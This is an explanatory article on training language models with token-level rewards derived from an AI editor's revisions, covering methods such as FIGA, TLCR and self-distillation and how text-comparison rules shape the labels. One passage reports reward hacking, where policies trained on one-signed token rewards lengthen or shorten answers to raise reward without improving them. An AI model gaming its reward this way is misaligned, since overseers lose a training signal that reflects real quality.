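# Whose Preferences a Model Learns When an AI's Edits Decide Which of Its Words Were Wrong

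## How can an edit tell a model which of its words were wrong?

In training from edits, one AI revises a language model's answer, a program compares the original with the revision, and further training makes the model less likely to write the words that the revision removed. Researchers developed such methods because the usual training on human feedback gives each answer a single score, without showing which words raised or lowered it. An edit does point to particular words, but the comparison looks the same whether the editor replaced a false word or a good one.

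### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The split depends on spelling, capitals and spaces, so "Red" at the start of a sentence and "red" in the middle of one can be different tokens.

The model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the system picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

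$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. The policy, $\pi$, is the language model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for them. For a language model, a reward is a number that rates what it wrote.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its rewards from people's comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the method that became standard. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that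 gives any answer a score. Finally, the policy (the model being trained) wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Developers now combine RLHF with imitation of good answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

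When a rater compares two answers, the preferred one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. The reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Because the rater judged whole answers, the reward model gives one score to the entire text, called a sequence-level reward.

### What a single score leaves out

Consider this answer to a question about the Earth's crust: "The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and iron." Oxygen and silicon belong there and iron does not. Suppose the answer gets a low score. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

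$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the score, $b$ is a baseline such as the average score for that prompt, and each term in the sum is the direction that would make one token of the answer more likely. The same number, $R - b$, multiplies every term. When it is negative, the update works against "oxygen" and "silicon" by the same factor as against "iron". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as one reason why credit assignment, the division of praise and blame among tokens, remains an active research problem.

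Newer algorithms often share this feature. Lambert notes that Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores several answers to a prompt against each other, gives every token in an answer the same value. Direct Preference Optimization trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model. According to *GAW-PO* (2026), it gives all tokens in a rejected response equal weight, even those that had nothing to do with the rejection.

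*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when reward is divided evenly across the output of a model that calls other programs. If the model fills in every argument of a call correctly but leaves out a required formatting tag, the penalty for the missing tag falls equally on the correct arguments. Even division also rewarded a mistake in one database query from the training data, where only the selected column was wrong but it was credited along with the rest.

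Training on many answers reduces this problem, because "oxygen" also appears in answers that score well, so the misplaced blame partly cancels out. Some algorithms also train a second network to estimate, at each token, how well the answer will score, but that network has to learn from the same whole-answer scores.

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the placement of the training signal matters. They had an editor repair texts in which a model broke an instruction about how to reason, such as an instruction to reason in Chinese. Before training, the model complied 13% of the time. Training on the whole of the repaired texts raised this to 40%. Training on only the repaired spans in the same texts raised it to 87%, although a span averaged less than two tokens. The editor had little room to be mistaken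 about what needed repair, because the instructions concerned matters such as language, format and length, where violations are fairly easy to establish. It is harder to establish what needs repair in answers to most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

### From an edit to a label

Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested that workers might edit a model's responses as an alternative to comparing them. Later methods mostly give the editing to an AI. In outline, the procedure has five steps:

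1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. An editor model, the AI that does the revising, rewrites the answer, usually under an instruction to change as little as possible.
3. A program lines up the two texts and works out which spans differ. This is edit extraction.
4. The program gives each token an edit label. A token that the editor removed or replaced counts as wrong, a token that the editor put in counts as right, and a token that appears in both texts is neutral.
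5. Training turns the labels into token-level rewards, for instance −1, +1 and 0, and makes the tokens labelled wrong less likely.

*Beyond Imitation* (2023) contains an early version of the rule in step 4. In the simplest form of step 5, each token has its own reward $r_t$, and the update becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If "iron" has a reward of −1 and the other tokens have 0, the update makes "iron" less likely and does not penalize "oxygen". The penalty applies to "iron" after "oxygen, silicon, and", rather than wherever the word occurs. But the model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a change that recurs over many edits can alter how it writes in general.

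Published methods differ from the outline in some ways. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and *TLCR* (2024) both start from stored collections of rejected responses, so the answer in step 1 need not come from the policy. Both then use the edits to train a network that rewards or penalises tokens in new answers, which extends the editor's choices well beyond the texts it edited. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on conversations with autistic children, uses GPT-4.1 to minimally rewrite replies that go along with a child's mistake and gives the tokens that differ extra weight in the penalty. Yakovleva and colleagues train on the replacement and apply no separate penalty to the old token, although raising one token's probability always lowers the combined probability of the others.

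### Two edits with the same labels

Xu and colleagues give the answer about the Earth's crust to illustrate their method. The editor replaces "iron" with "aluminium". Jefferson Lab's *10 Most Abundant Elements in the Earth's Crust* lists aluminium at 8.23% of the crust by weight and iron at 5.63%, so the program is correct to label "iron" wrong and "aluminium" right.

Even this edit changes more than the error. The original answer also mentions iron's role in the Earth's magnetic field and core, and the revision replaces this with a remark about aluminium in clays and feldspars. The statement about iron was true, but the rule still marks the removed words as wrong. Both versions also wrongly describe silicon, an element, as a mineral group. The editor left that phrase unchanged, so its tokens count as neutral.

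In a made-up example, a user asks how to cook rice, and the policy writes, "Rinse the rice, then simmer it for about twelve minutes." The editor model returns the same sentence with "about" changed to "approximately". Nothing was wrong with "about", but the program finds one replaced word and applies the same rule.

| | Crust | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Word in the original answer | iron | about |
| Word in the revision | aluminium | approximately |
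| Label on the old word | wrong | wrong |
| Label on the new word | right | right |
| Was the old word a mistake? | yes | no |

The two cases differ only in the last row, which the program has no access to. Training will therefore make "about" less likely in such a sentence, just as it makes "iron" less likely in the other. A single swap of this kind hardly matters, but the same swap repeated across thousands of answers might.

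Actual edits are similar to the rice example. Xu and colleagues show how Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, revised an explanation of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and a second tries to distinguish it from real data. Claude 2 changed "real or fake" to "real or artificially generated", which Xu and colleagues present as a revision of words that might cause safety issues. But "fake" is the customary term for such data, and a reader could reasonably prefer it. Claude 2 also added a closing sentence, though the prompt had asked for minimal changes.

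The method assumes, as Xu and colleagues state openly, that an edit improves the response and that the editor changes something only where the change brings the text closer to human values. If that holds, every replaced token was worse than its replacement. Where it fails, the label records a preference for one wording over another, and it matters whose preference it is.

### Where a preference can enter

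There are four places where one can enter: the human raters, the editing instructions, the editor model and the comparison program.

Human raters decide which responses count as rejected, and in many methods the editor revises those responses. Raters have more influence in *TLCR*, because the editor model is also given the chosen response and must infer why the raters preferred it. Each group of raters has its own makeup. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. Some methods don't use general raters. Lai and colleagues take their standard from the principles of a behavioural therapy, under which a therapist should not praise or affirm a child's wrong answer.

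The editing instructions reflect the preferences of whoever writes them. Xu and colleagues asked Claude 2 for minimal changes that would make the response more helpful. Asking for a more accurate or shorter response could well have produced different edits, and so different labels. Human raters also follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the guidelines and answered the contractors' questions about borderline cases.

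An editor model's own training affects its edits. The companies that built Claude 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 had put them through preference training, so an edit may reflect what other raters preferred under other instructions. A model asked for a minimal edit still has choices to make. In the training set of Lai and colleagues, the chosen and rejected responses were on average only 37% alike by a measure based on edit distance (a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other), though the replies were very short, which makes any rewrite look large. An expert in autism intervention also reviewed the 1,000 training pairs that GPT-4.1 had produced and kept 912, discarding those that broke the therapy's requirements.

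The comparison program's rules determine which tokens are labelled wrong, even though the program has no preferences about wording. If the editor adds a missing warning, the original contains no token to label wrong. If the editor moves a sentence, a simple program may treat the move as a deletion and an insertion, and penalise a sentence that the editor kept. A program that compares characters can also mark a smaller change than one that compares whole words, because two long words may share most of their letters. Lai and colleagues, whose texts are in Chinese, offer the option of finding the changes character by character and then mapping them back onto tokens.

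## How do training methods turn an AI's revision into a reward for each word?

Most published methods don't use the simple rewards of −1, +1 and 0. Early ones used other fixed numbers or trained a second network to predict the editor's choices. Several methods from 2026 calculate the reward from a model's probabilities, without comparing two finished texts. These differences affect how strongly an editor's taste in words influences training, and whether the editor must change a word before training discourages it.

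### Edits between existing texts

Researchers trained language models on text edits before they had AI editors to produce them. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) used pairs of existing texts in which one fitted human values better than the other. An algorithm worked out a series of edits that turned the worse text into the better one, and a language model learned to write out these steps, which a person could follow and correct. The researchers then refined the model with reinforcement learning, but they did not give each edited word its own reward.

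Later methods kept the comparison but dropped the written-out steps. *Beyond Imitation* and *TLCR* both cite Liu and colleagues as the inspiration for finding important tokens with Levenshtein distance, an edit distance that counts additions, deletions and substitutions.

### Fixed weights for added and removed words

In FIGA, the method of *Beyond Imitation*, the editor model is ChatGPT and the policy is Alpaca-7b, a small language model. The procedure runs as follows:

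1. Alpaca answers prompts for which a good reference answer already exists.
2. A reward model scores both answers. The researchers keep a prompt only if Alpaca's answer scores below 1, the reference scores above 3 and the two differ by more than 3.5.
3. ChatGPT compares the answers and picks one of four reasons why Alpaca's is worse: missing detail, inaccuracy, poor structure, or another fault such as harmful content.
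4. ChatGPT revises Alpaca's answer as little as possible, under a prompt written for that reason and with the reference answer in view.
5. A program finds the added, removed and replaced tokens, and training weights them differently.

The researchers collected 17,333 examples this way. A revision took 39 editing operations on average, about half as many as it would take to turn Alpaca's answer into the reference. The revisions raised the average reward score from −1.07 to 1.78, while the references averaged 3.94. The researchers still preferred the revisions as training targets because they stay closer to what Alpaca would write by itself.

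With $\hat y$ for Alpaca's answer and $\tilde y$ for the revision, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \tilde r_t \log \pi(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_{t} \hat r_t \log \pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

The first sum runs over the revision. Its weight $\tilde r_t$ equals $\alpha$ for a token that ChatGPT added and $\gamma$ for one that it kept. The second sum runs over the original, where $\hat r_t$ equals $\beta$ for a token that ChatGPT removed and 0 for the rest. Lowering the loss makes the added tokens more likely and the removed tokens less likely. The researchers set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$. If ChatGPT changed "about" to "approximately" in the sentence about cooking rice, training would make "approximately" more likely with a weight of 1 and "about" less likely with a weight of 0.5. The other words would have a weight of 0.

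As the probability of "about" approaches zero, its logarithm in the second sum falls without limit, and so does the loss. Training on negative examples is often unstable for this reason. FIGA therefore penalises a removed token only if the model had given it a probability above roughly 55%, and the results depended heavily on this filter. The penalty applies to words the model was fairly sure of, including its habits of phrasing, but not to words it chose almost by chance.

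FIGA averaged 34.9 over seven measures, against 31.7 for Alpaca before training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, limits how far each update can move the policy. It reached 33.1 with over four times as many prompts. FIGA still scored 34.2 with $\beta$ set to 0, which removed the penalty on deleted words, so most of its gain came from the words that ChatGPT added. The remaining 0.7 points came almost entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where the penalty raised the score from 37 to 42. On the other six measures, small gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Penalizing deleted words may help mainly where the words were false, but one test is weak evidence for that.

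### A network that learns the editor's choices

FIGA's weights apply only to answers that ChatGPT has edited. The two 2024 methods that train a network on the edits can also reward tokens in new answers.

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues describe annotators who edit the less preferred responses. In the experiments, the annotator was Claude 2. It received the question and the rejected response but not the chosen one, so it had no indication of what the raters had liked better.

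Xu and colleagues define the reward of a whole response as the average of its token rewards:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Then they apply the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one item:

$$P(\tilde y \text{ preferred to } \hat y) = \sigma\big(R(\tilde y) - R(\hat y)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the token rewards to raise this probability for every edited pair. If the two texts have the same length and the words they share earn the same rewards in both, those rewards cancel out. In the rice example, only $r(\text{approximately}) - r(\text{about})$ remains, and the network learns to increase it. The size of a reward depends on how consistently the editor prefers one kind of word to another over the whole dataset, and nobody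 sets it in advance.

The cancellation fails when an edit changes the length. Writing $\tilde T$ and $\hat T$ for the lengths of the revision and the original, the difference in reward is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde T} - \frac{1}{\hat T}\Big)\sum_{\text{kept}} r_t \;+\; \frac{1}{\tilde T}\sum_{\text{added}} r_t \;-\; \frac{1}{\hat T}\sum_{\text{removed}} r_t$$

Suppose the editor adds 20 tokens to an answer of 100 and changes nothing else. Each added token gets a weight of 1/120, and each kept token gets 1/120 − 1/100, or −1/600. Together, the 100 kept tokens lose as much weight as the 20 added tokens gain. The formula therefore slightly penalizes words the editor left alone when an answer gets longer, and Claude 2 did lengthen some answers. Xu and colleagues drop the first term as an approximation and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of allocating reward works.

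They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, with an AI judge comparing its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Ordinary PPO won 46.5% of the comparisons. PPO with Claude 2's edits won 51.2% when each answer got a single score and 51.6% when each token got its own. All three figures have a margin of 1.8 points. The edited pairs therefore made better training data than the original ones, but scoring tokens instead of whole answers made no measurable difference to quality. With token scores, PPO reached its best result in two hours instead of four.

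### Confidence as the size of the reward

In *TLCR*, the editor model is GPT-4, which sees the chosen response as well as the rejected one that it edits. After the comparison by Levenshtein distance, a classifier $D$ learns to estimate the probability that a token is a good choice, given the prompt and the words before it. Its target $p_t$ is 1 for tokens that GPT-4 put in, 0 for tokens that it took out and 0.5 for tokens that it kept. Training minimises the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the estimates are from the targets:

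$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p_t \log D(y_t) - (1 - p_t)\log\big(1 - D(y_t)\big)$$

During reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers, and each token receives

$$r_t = 2\,D(y_t) - 1$$

An estimate of 0.95 becomes a reward of 0.9, an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0, and an estimate of 0.2 becomes −0.6.

These values reflect how often GPT-4 replaces a word, not how bad the word is, though the researchers read them as degrees of preference. A classifier minimises cross-entropy by predicting the average target for tokens in similar contexts. If 30% of the examples of "about" are labelled wrong and the other 70% are labelled neutral, the average target is 0.35 and the reward is −0.3. A harmless word that GPT-4 always replaces would get −1, the same as a false claim that it always replaces.

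Examples in *TLCR* include both kinds. When an answer stated that Elon Musk runs the company Mars, the classifier marked the name as bad. When another gave the wrong year for when a chief executive started, it marked only the last two digits, "08". It also marked "samoosa". The researchers attribute this to a spelling error, but "samoosa" is a normal spelling in South Africa. On held-out text, the classifier predicted GPT-4's edit labels with 81.4% accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that it reflects human preferences, but no person had labelled the tokens.

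To test whether the token rewards themselves helped, the researchers trained versions of Llama-2-7B with different rewards and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions whose answers GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10. Each score is the average of three training runs.

| Training signal | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers only | 3.90 |
| PPO with GPT-4's edits, one score per answer | 4.21 |
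| PPO with the raters' original pairs, one score per answer | 4.68 |
| GPT-4's edits, token rewards fixed at −1, 0 or +1 | 4.89 |
| GPT-4's edits, token rewards of $2D - 1$ | 5.04 |

The second and last rows use the same edits. Training on them as pairs of whole answers produced a worse model than training on the raters' pairs, but training on them as token labels produced a better one, so the benefit came from marking where the edits were. Fixed rewards provided most of that benefit, and using the classifier's confidence added 0.15 points. In a small human evaluation, five people chose among four models' answers to 100 prompts. The version with $2D - 1$ received 45% of their votes, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

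Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since their edits helped when used as whole-answer pairs and token rewards added almost nothing. The studies used different editors, prompts and judges, and their edits may also have differed in size. A reward model can easily distinguish a text that Claude 2 has expanded from the original, but a change of two or three words is hard to detect from one score per answer. Neither study tested whether edit size explains the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

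*TLCR* also reports that the policy wrote longer answers when trained with positive rewards alone and shorter ones with negative rewards alone. PPO maximises the total reward over an answer, so if no token can score below zero, each further token can only add to the total, and if none can score above zero, stopping early avoids losses. In both cases the policy drifted far from its starting point and its text became less predictable, which the researchers classify as reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises without the answers improving. Balancing positive and negative rewards removes the blanket incentive to lengthen or shorten answers, but an editor that mostly inserts words could bring part of it back, because insertions produce positive labels without matching negative ones.

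### The rewriter's probability for each token

Both networks described so far learned from labels that a comparison program assigned. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, trained a network to do the rewriting and took the rewards directly from its probabilities. They worked on multiple-choice questions and mathematics, where an answer key shows whether the final answer is correct.

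In one of their examples, a model had to fill the gap in the series 1.25, 7.5, …, 270, 1620. It correctly wrote that each number is six times the one before, which makes the missing number 45, but then picked the wrong answer option. A single score for the whole answer would penalise the correct reasoning along with the wrong choice.

The method has three stages. First, Claude 2 receives the question, the correct solution and a wrong solution by the policy, along with a few examples written by people. It identifies the first faulty step and then corrects the solution with minimal changes. Second, a smaller model learns to reproduce these corrections and becomes the rewriter. Third, the policy writes new solutions, and the rewriter goes through each one token by token. Given the question, the correct solution, the policy's solution and the words so far, it assigns the next token a probability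 $P_{\text{rw}}(y_t)$, which becomes the reward:

$$r_t = \text{clip}\big(P_{\text{rw}}(y_t) - 0.5,\; a,\; b\big)$$

The function "clip" limits values to the range from $a$ to $b$. A token that the rewriter would keep has a probability near 1, and a token that it would replace has a probability near 0. For wrong solutions, the limits are −0.1 and 0, so the method penalizes tokens that the rewriter would replace and gives no rewards. For correct solutions, the limits are 0 and 0.5, so tokens that the rewriter would keep earn a reward and no token is penalized.

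These limits matter for words like "about". The rewriter's preference among good words can lead to a penalty only in a wrong solution, because a solution that matches the answer key gets no penalties. If the rewriter gave "about" a probability of 0.45, "approximately" 0.35 and "roughly" 0.2, then "about" would get −0.05 despite being the most likely choice, because several good words share the probability. This should be uncommon, since the rewriter sees the original and has learned to copy most of it. The penalty also stays small, at a fifth of the largest possible reward.

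Alongside the rewards, the policy learns to imitate the rewriter's corrected solutions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t})$$

The weight $w_t$ is larger for tokens that the rewriter added or replaced, which a program again finds through the Levenshtein distance.

The method raised the average accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter policy from 64.7% to 68.6% on four question-answering tests and from 41.0% to 44.3% on four mathematics tests. Ordinary PPO slightly lowered both averages. A 7-billion-parameter policy gained 3.2 points on question answering and 1.3 on mathematics. But on the smaller model's mathematics tests, simply imitating correct solutions and the rewriter's corrections reached 38.1%, nearly the same as the full method's 38.2%. Chen and colleagues also ran FIGA on the question-answering tests, where it lowered both models'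 averages.

The model seems to have learned mostly by imitating the rewriter's corrected texts, with token-level rewards adding a little. Chen and colleagues tested this by training the larger model with one part of the method removed at a time. Without token-level rewards, accuracy fell by less than one point on three tests and rose slightly on the fourth, GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Without imitation, accuracy on GSM8k fell from 58.2% to 7.4%, far below the 56.6% the policy had scored before this training. The researchers attribute this drop to the number of possible tokens, since a penalty discourages one wrong token but the policy must still find the right one among tens of thousands.

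The smaller policy scored about 0.8 points higher on both kinds of task with a rewriter of its own size than with the larger one. Chen and colleagues suspect that a rewriter built from the same model as the policy words things similarly, so its probabilities fit the policy's text better. If so, a mismatched rewriter penalises the policy partly for its writing style.

### Token rewards without an editor

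More recent methods get token rewards without needing anyone to write a better version of the answer. *TGDPO* (2025) takes the rewards from an existing reward model and uses them to adjust Direct Preference Optimization. That algorithm normally uses a single constant to control how far the policy may move from its starting point, and *TGDPO* varies the constant with each token's reward. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), an AI judge gives a verdict on an answer, and the method calculates how strongly each token influenced the verdict. But tracing a verdict back to the word "iron" does not identify the word that should have been there.

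Another group of methods keeps the idea of a better-informed reader. They grew out of distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

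$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\big[\log \pi(v) - \log \pi_T(v)\big]$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The formula contains no labels or rewards, but it leads to the same kind of update as the methods above. Taking the gradient and reversing its sign, since training moves downhill, gives

$$\sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\big[\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi(v)\big]\,\nabla \log \pi(v)$$

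This is the average update from a token-level reward of

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t)$$

If the student gives "about" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the reward is −0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.006, the reward is −4.6. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this reward has no fixed bound, whereas a reward of $2D - 1$ always lies between −1 and 1.

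The reward at any position, averaged over the student's choices, equals minus the KL divergence. This average is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every possible word. Under an edit label, a word that the editor leaves alone is neutral, but here a difference in taste between student and teacher produces a reward or a penalty even where the teacher would usually have chosen the same word itself.

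The teacher can be the same model as the student, rather than a larger one, with extra information in its prompt. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes one such method, Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO, which gives the teacher a verified solution or the correct answer and gives the student only the question. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed at each step, because otherwise it could reduce the divergence by moving them towards the student's, regardless of the solution. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) says the extra information can also be test cases or error messages from a compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

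### A model that revises itself

SDPO and related methods need a good solution or detailed feedback for each problem. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn from only its own attempt and one bit of feedback on whether that attempt was right. Their method trains one model as both generator and reviser.

In the first phase, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks the final answers. The researchers then add a phrase after each attempt. If the attempt was correct, the phrase introduces a rephrasing. If it was wrong, the phrase is "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." The model then writes a new solution, and the researchers keep the revisions that end in the correct answer, using about 6,000 of them as training data. The model learns to produce the revision from the attempt and the phrase,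 and also to produce the entire sequence, including any false start, from the question alone.

In the second phase the researchers freeze a copy of the model as the reviser and go on training the original as the generator. The generator writes a solution $y$, and the program checks it. The reviser then receives the question, the solution and the matching phrase $c$, but it does not write out a revision. For each token of the generator's solution, the method computes how likely the reviser would be to write that token at that point in a new attempt. The reward has the same form as in distillation:

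$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{rev}}(y_t \mid x, y, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

He and colleagues write this quantity with the opposite sign, so that positive values mark tokens to avoid.

One bit of information about the whole answer produced fairly precise feedback on individual tokens. The researchers sorted the tokens of 200 responses by how much the two sets of probabilities differed. In wrong answers, the difference was concentrated in a few tokens, while in correct answers it was spread more evenly. In one wrong solution, tokens in a faulty symmetry argument received penalties, and tokens in a correct coordinate method received positive rewards. The labels could not depend on a comparison program's rules because no such program was used.

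However, the phrase itself introduces a preference. When an answer is correct, the reviser is asked to rephrase it, and He and colleagues observed that the model's rephrasings were usually shorter. They suggest that this may have encouraged brevity in the second phase, where responses shrank to about half their length. Shorter answers take less compute and are often welcome, but the extra tokens in the longer answers were not errors. They resemble the words that ChatGPT would cut for style in FIGA.

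The researchers tested the method on two small open models and averaged the results over eight mathematics and programming tests. They gave each method the same questions and a comparable number of generated answers.

| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| After the first phase | 57.6% | 50.3% |
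| After both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

Training on complete revisions brought 7.8 of the 10.5 points gained by the first model and 9.2 of the 10.4 gained by the second, and the token rewards brought the rest. As in Chen and colleagues' work, training on corrected texts improved accuracy more than scoring single tokens did. The token-reward phase produced only marginal gains in a model that had not had the revision training. It is useful partly because it is efficient, since it needs one response per question and makes the final model's answers shorter. When the researchers replaced the frozen reviser with the improved model and continued training, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose by at least three more points.

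He et al. limit their claims to problems with checkable answers. They also expect trouble with models that reason at length before answering, because a false start may be useful exploration, and token-level rewards could penalize it as a mistake.

### Criteria in place of a revision

*Using Experience Twice* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents, models that carry out a series of actions. The policy attempts a task eight times, then reads its attempts, without their scores, and proposes four sets of written criteria. In an online shop, for example, only some attempts might check a product's features before buying, and a criterion can describe that difference. A separate model rates each attempt on each criterion, and the method keeps the set whose ratings best match the order of the actual results.

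With this set, $B$, added to the prompt, the method recalculates the probability of every token that the policy wrote:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, B, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token then receives $A + \alpha\Delta_t$, where $A$ is the score of the whole attempt relative to the other seven and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the criteria halve the probability of a word, its reward falls by about 0.007, whereas the scores of whole attempts typically differ by one or two. Success at the task therefore determines most of the reward, and the policy's reading of its own criteria adjusts it slightly. In the second phase of He and colleagues' method, by contrast, the reviser's probabilities are the entire training signal. The slight adjustments to whole-attempt scores still seem to help. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate was higher with them than with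 whole-attempt scores alone, by 12.1 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 3.4 points for one with 4 billion.

The table compares the main methods. In the last three rows, the reader with extra information scores the policy's own words, and nobody edits them during that stage of training.

| Method | Who edits | What the editor sees | How the change becomes a number |
|---|---|---|---|
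| Liu and colleagues | No editor: an algorithm infers edits between existing texts | Not applicable | No number for each word: the model learns to write out the edits |
| *Beyond Imitation* | ChatGPT | The policy's answer and a reference answer | Weight of 1 for added tokens, −0.5 for removed ones, 0 for kept ones |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude 2 | The question and the rejected response | A network learns token rewards whose average is higher for the revision |
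| *TLCR* | GPT-4 | The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response | $2D - 1$, where $D$ is a classifier's estimate that the token is good |
| Chen and colleagues | A small model trained on Claude 2's rewrites | The question, the correct solution and the policy's solution | The rewriter's probability for the token minus 0.5, clipped |
| He and colleagues, second phase | A frozen copy of the policy, as reviser | The question, the policy's answer and whether it was right | Logarithm of the reviser's probability minus that of the policy's |
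| SDPO, as described in *DemoPSD* | The policy itself, as teacher | The question and a verified solution or answer | Logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the policy's |
| Wu and colleagues | The policy itself, with criteria in its prompt | The task and the selected criteria | 0.01 times the change in log-probability, added to the score of the whole attempt |

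## How much is decided by the program that compares the two texts?

When an editor replaces "about" with "approximately" and changes nothing else, all programs that compare whole words give the same labels. The labels start to differ between programs when the editor moves a word or rewrites a longer passage, and they then depend partly on rules that nobody wrote with human preferences in mind. Researchers in grammatical error correction and machine translation ran into this problem years before anyone trained a chatbot on edits, and measured some of its effects.

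### Three ways to move one word

FIGA, *TLCR* and Chen and colleagues' method all rely on the Levenshtein distance. A program finds this smallest number of edits by filling in a table. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ words of the original and the first $j$ words of the revision, then

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete a word)} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert a word)} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + c & \text{(keep or replace a word)} \end{cases}$$

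where $c$ is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ.

Suppose the policy writes "often he goes" and the editor changes it to "he often goes". Both are correct English. The rows of the table stand for the original and the columns for the revision:

| | (start) | he | often | goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| he | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| goes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

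The distance is the number in the bottom right corner, 2. To find the edits themselves, the program works back from that corner to the top left, each time moving to a cell that could have produced the current number. The first step is forced, because "goes" matches "goes". It leads to the 2 in the row for "he" and the column for "often", and that number could have come from any of three neighbouring cells. Each gives a different set of labels:

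| Alignment | Labelled wrong in the original | Labelled right in the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "often", keep "he", insert "often" | often | often |
| Insert "he", keep "often", delete "he" | he | he |
| Replace "often" with "he" and "he" with "often" | often, he | he, often |

All three cost 2, so the distance alone cannot settle which words were wrong. A simple program takes whichever option its code checks first.

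The choice of alignment affects training. Penalising "often" at the start of the sentence discourages the word order that the editor changed. Penalising "he" after "often" discourages a good next word, so the second and third alignments would make the policy less likely to finish the sentence properly once it has written "often".

### Omissions, agreement and split words

When the editor only adds words, as in changing "Take the tablets." to "Take the tablets with food.", no words are marked for a penalty. The policy wrote a full stop where "with" should have come, but the full stop appears in both texts, so it counts as neutral. Rewarding "with" after "tablets" indirectly lowers the probability of a full stop there, but a method that only penalises removed words would learn nothing from this edit.

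Grammar can also spread one mistake over several labels. Suppose a question concerns one dog, and the editor changes "The dogs chase their tails" to "The dog chases its tail". Only "dogs" was false, and the other three changes follow from correcting it. The comparison still labels all four old words wrong, so training penalises the policy for writing "chase" after "The dogs", even though that verb form was correct.

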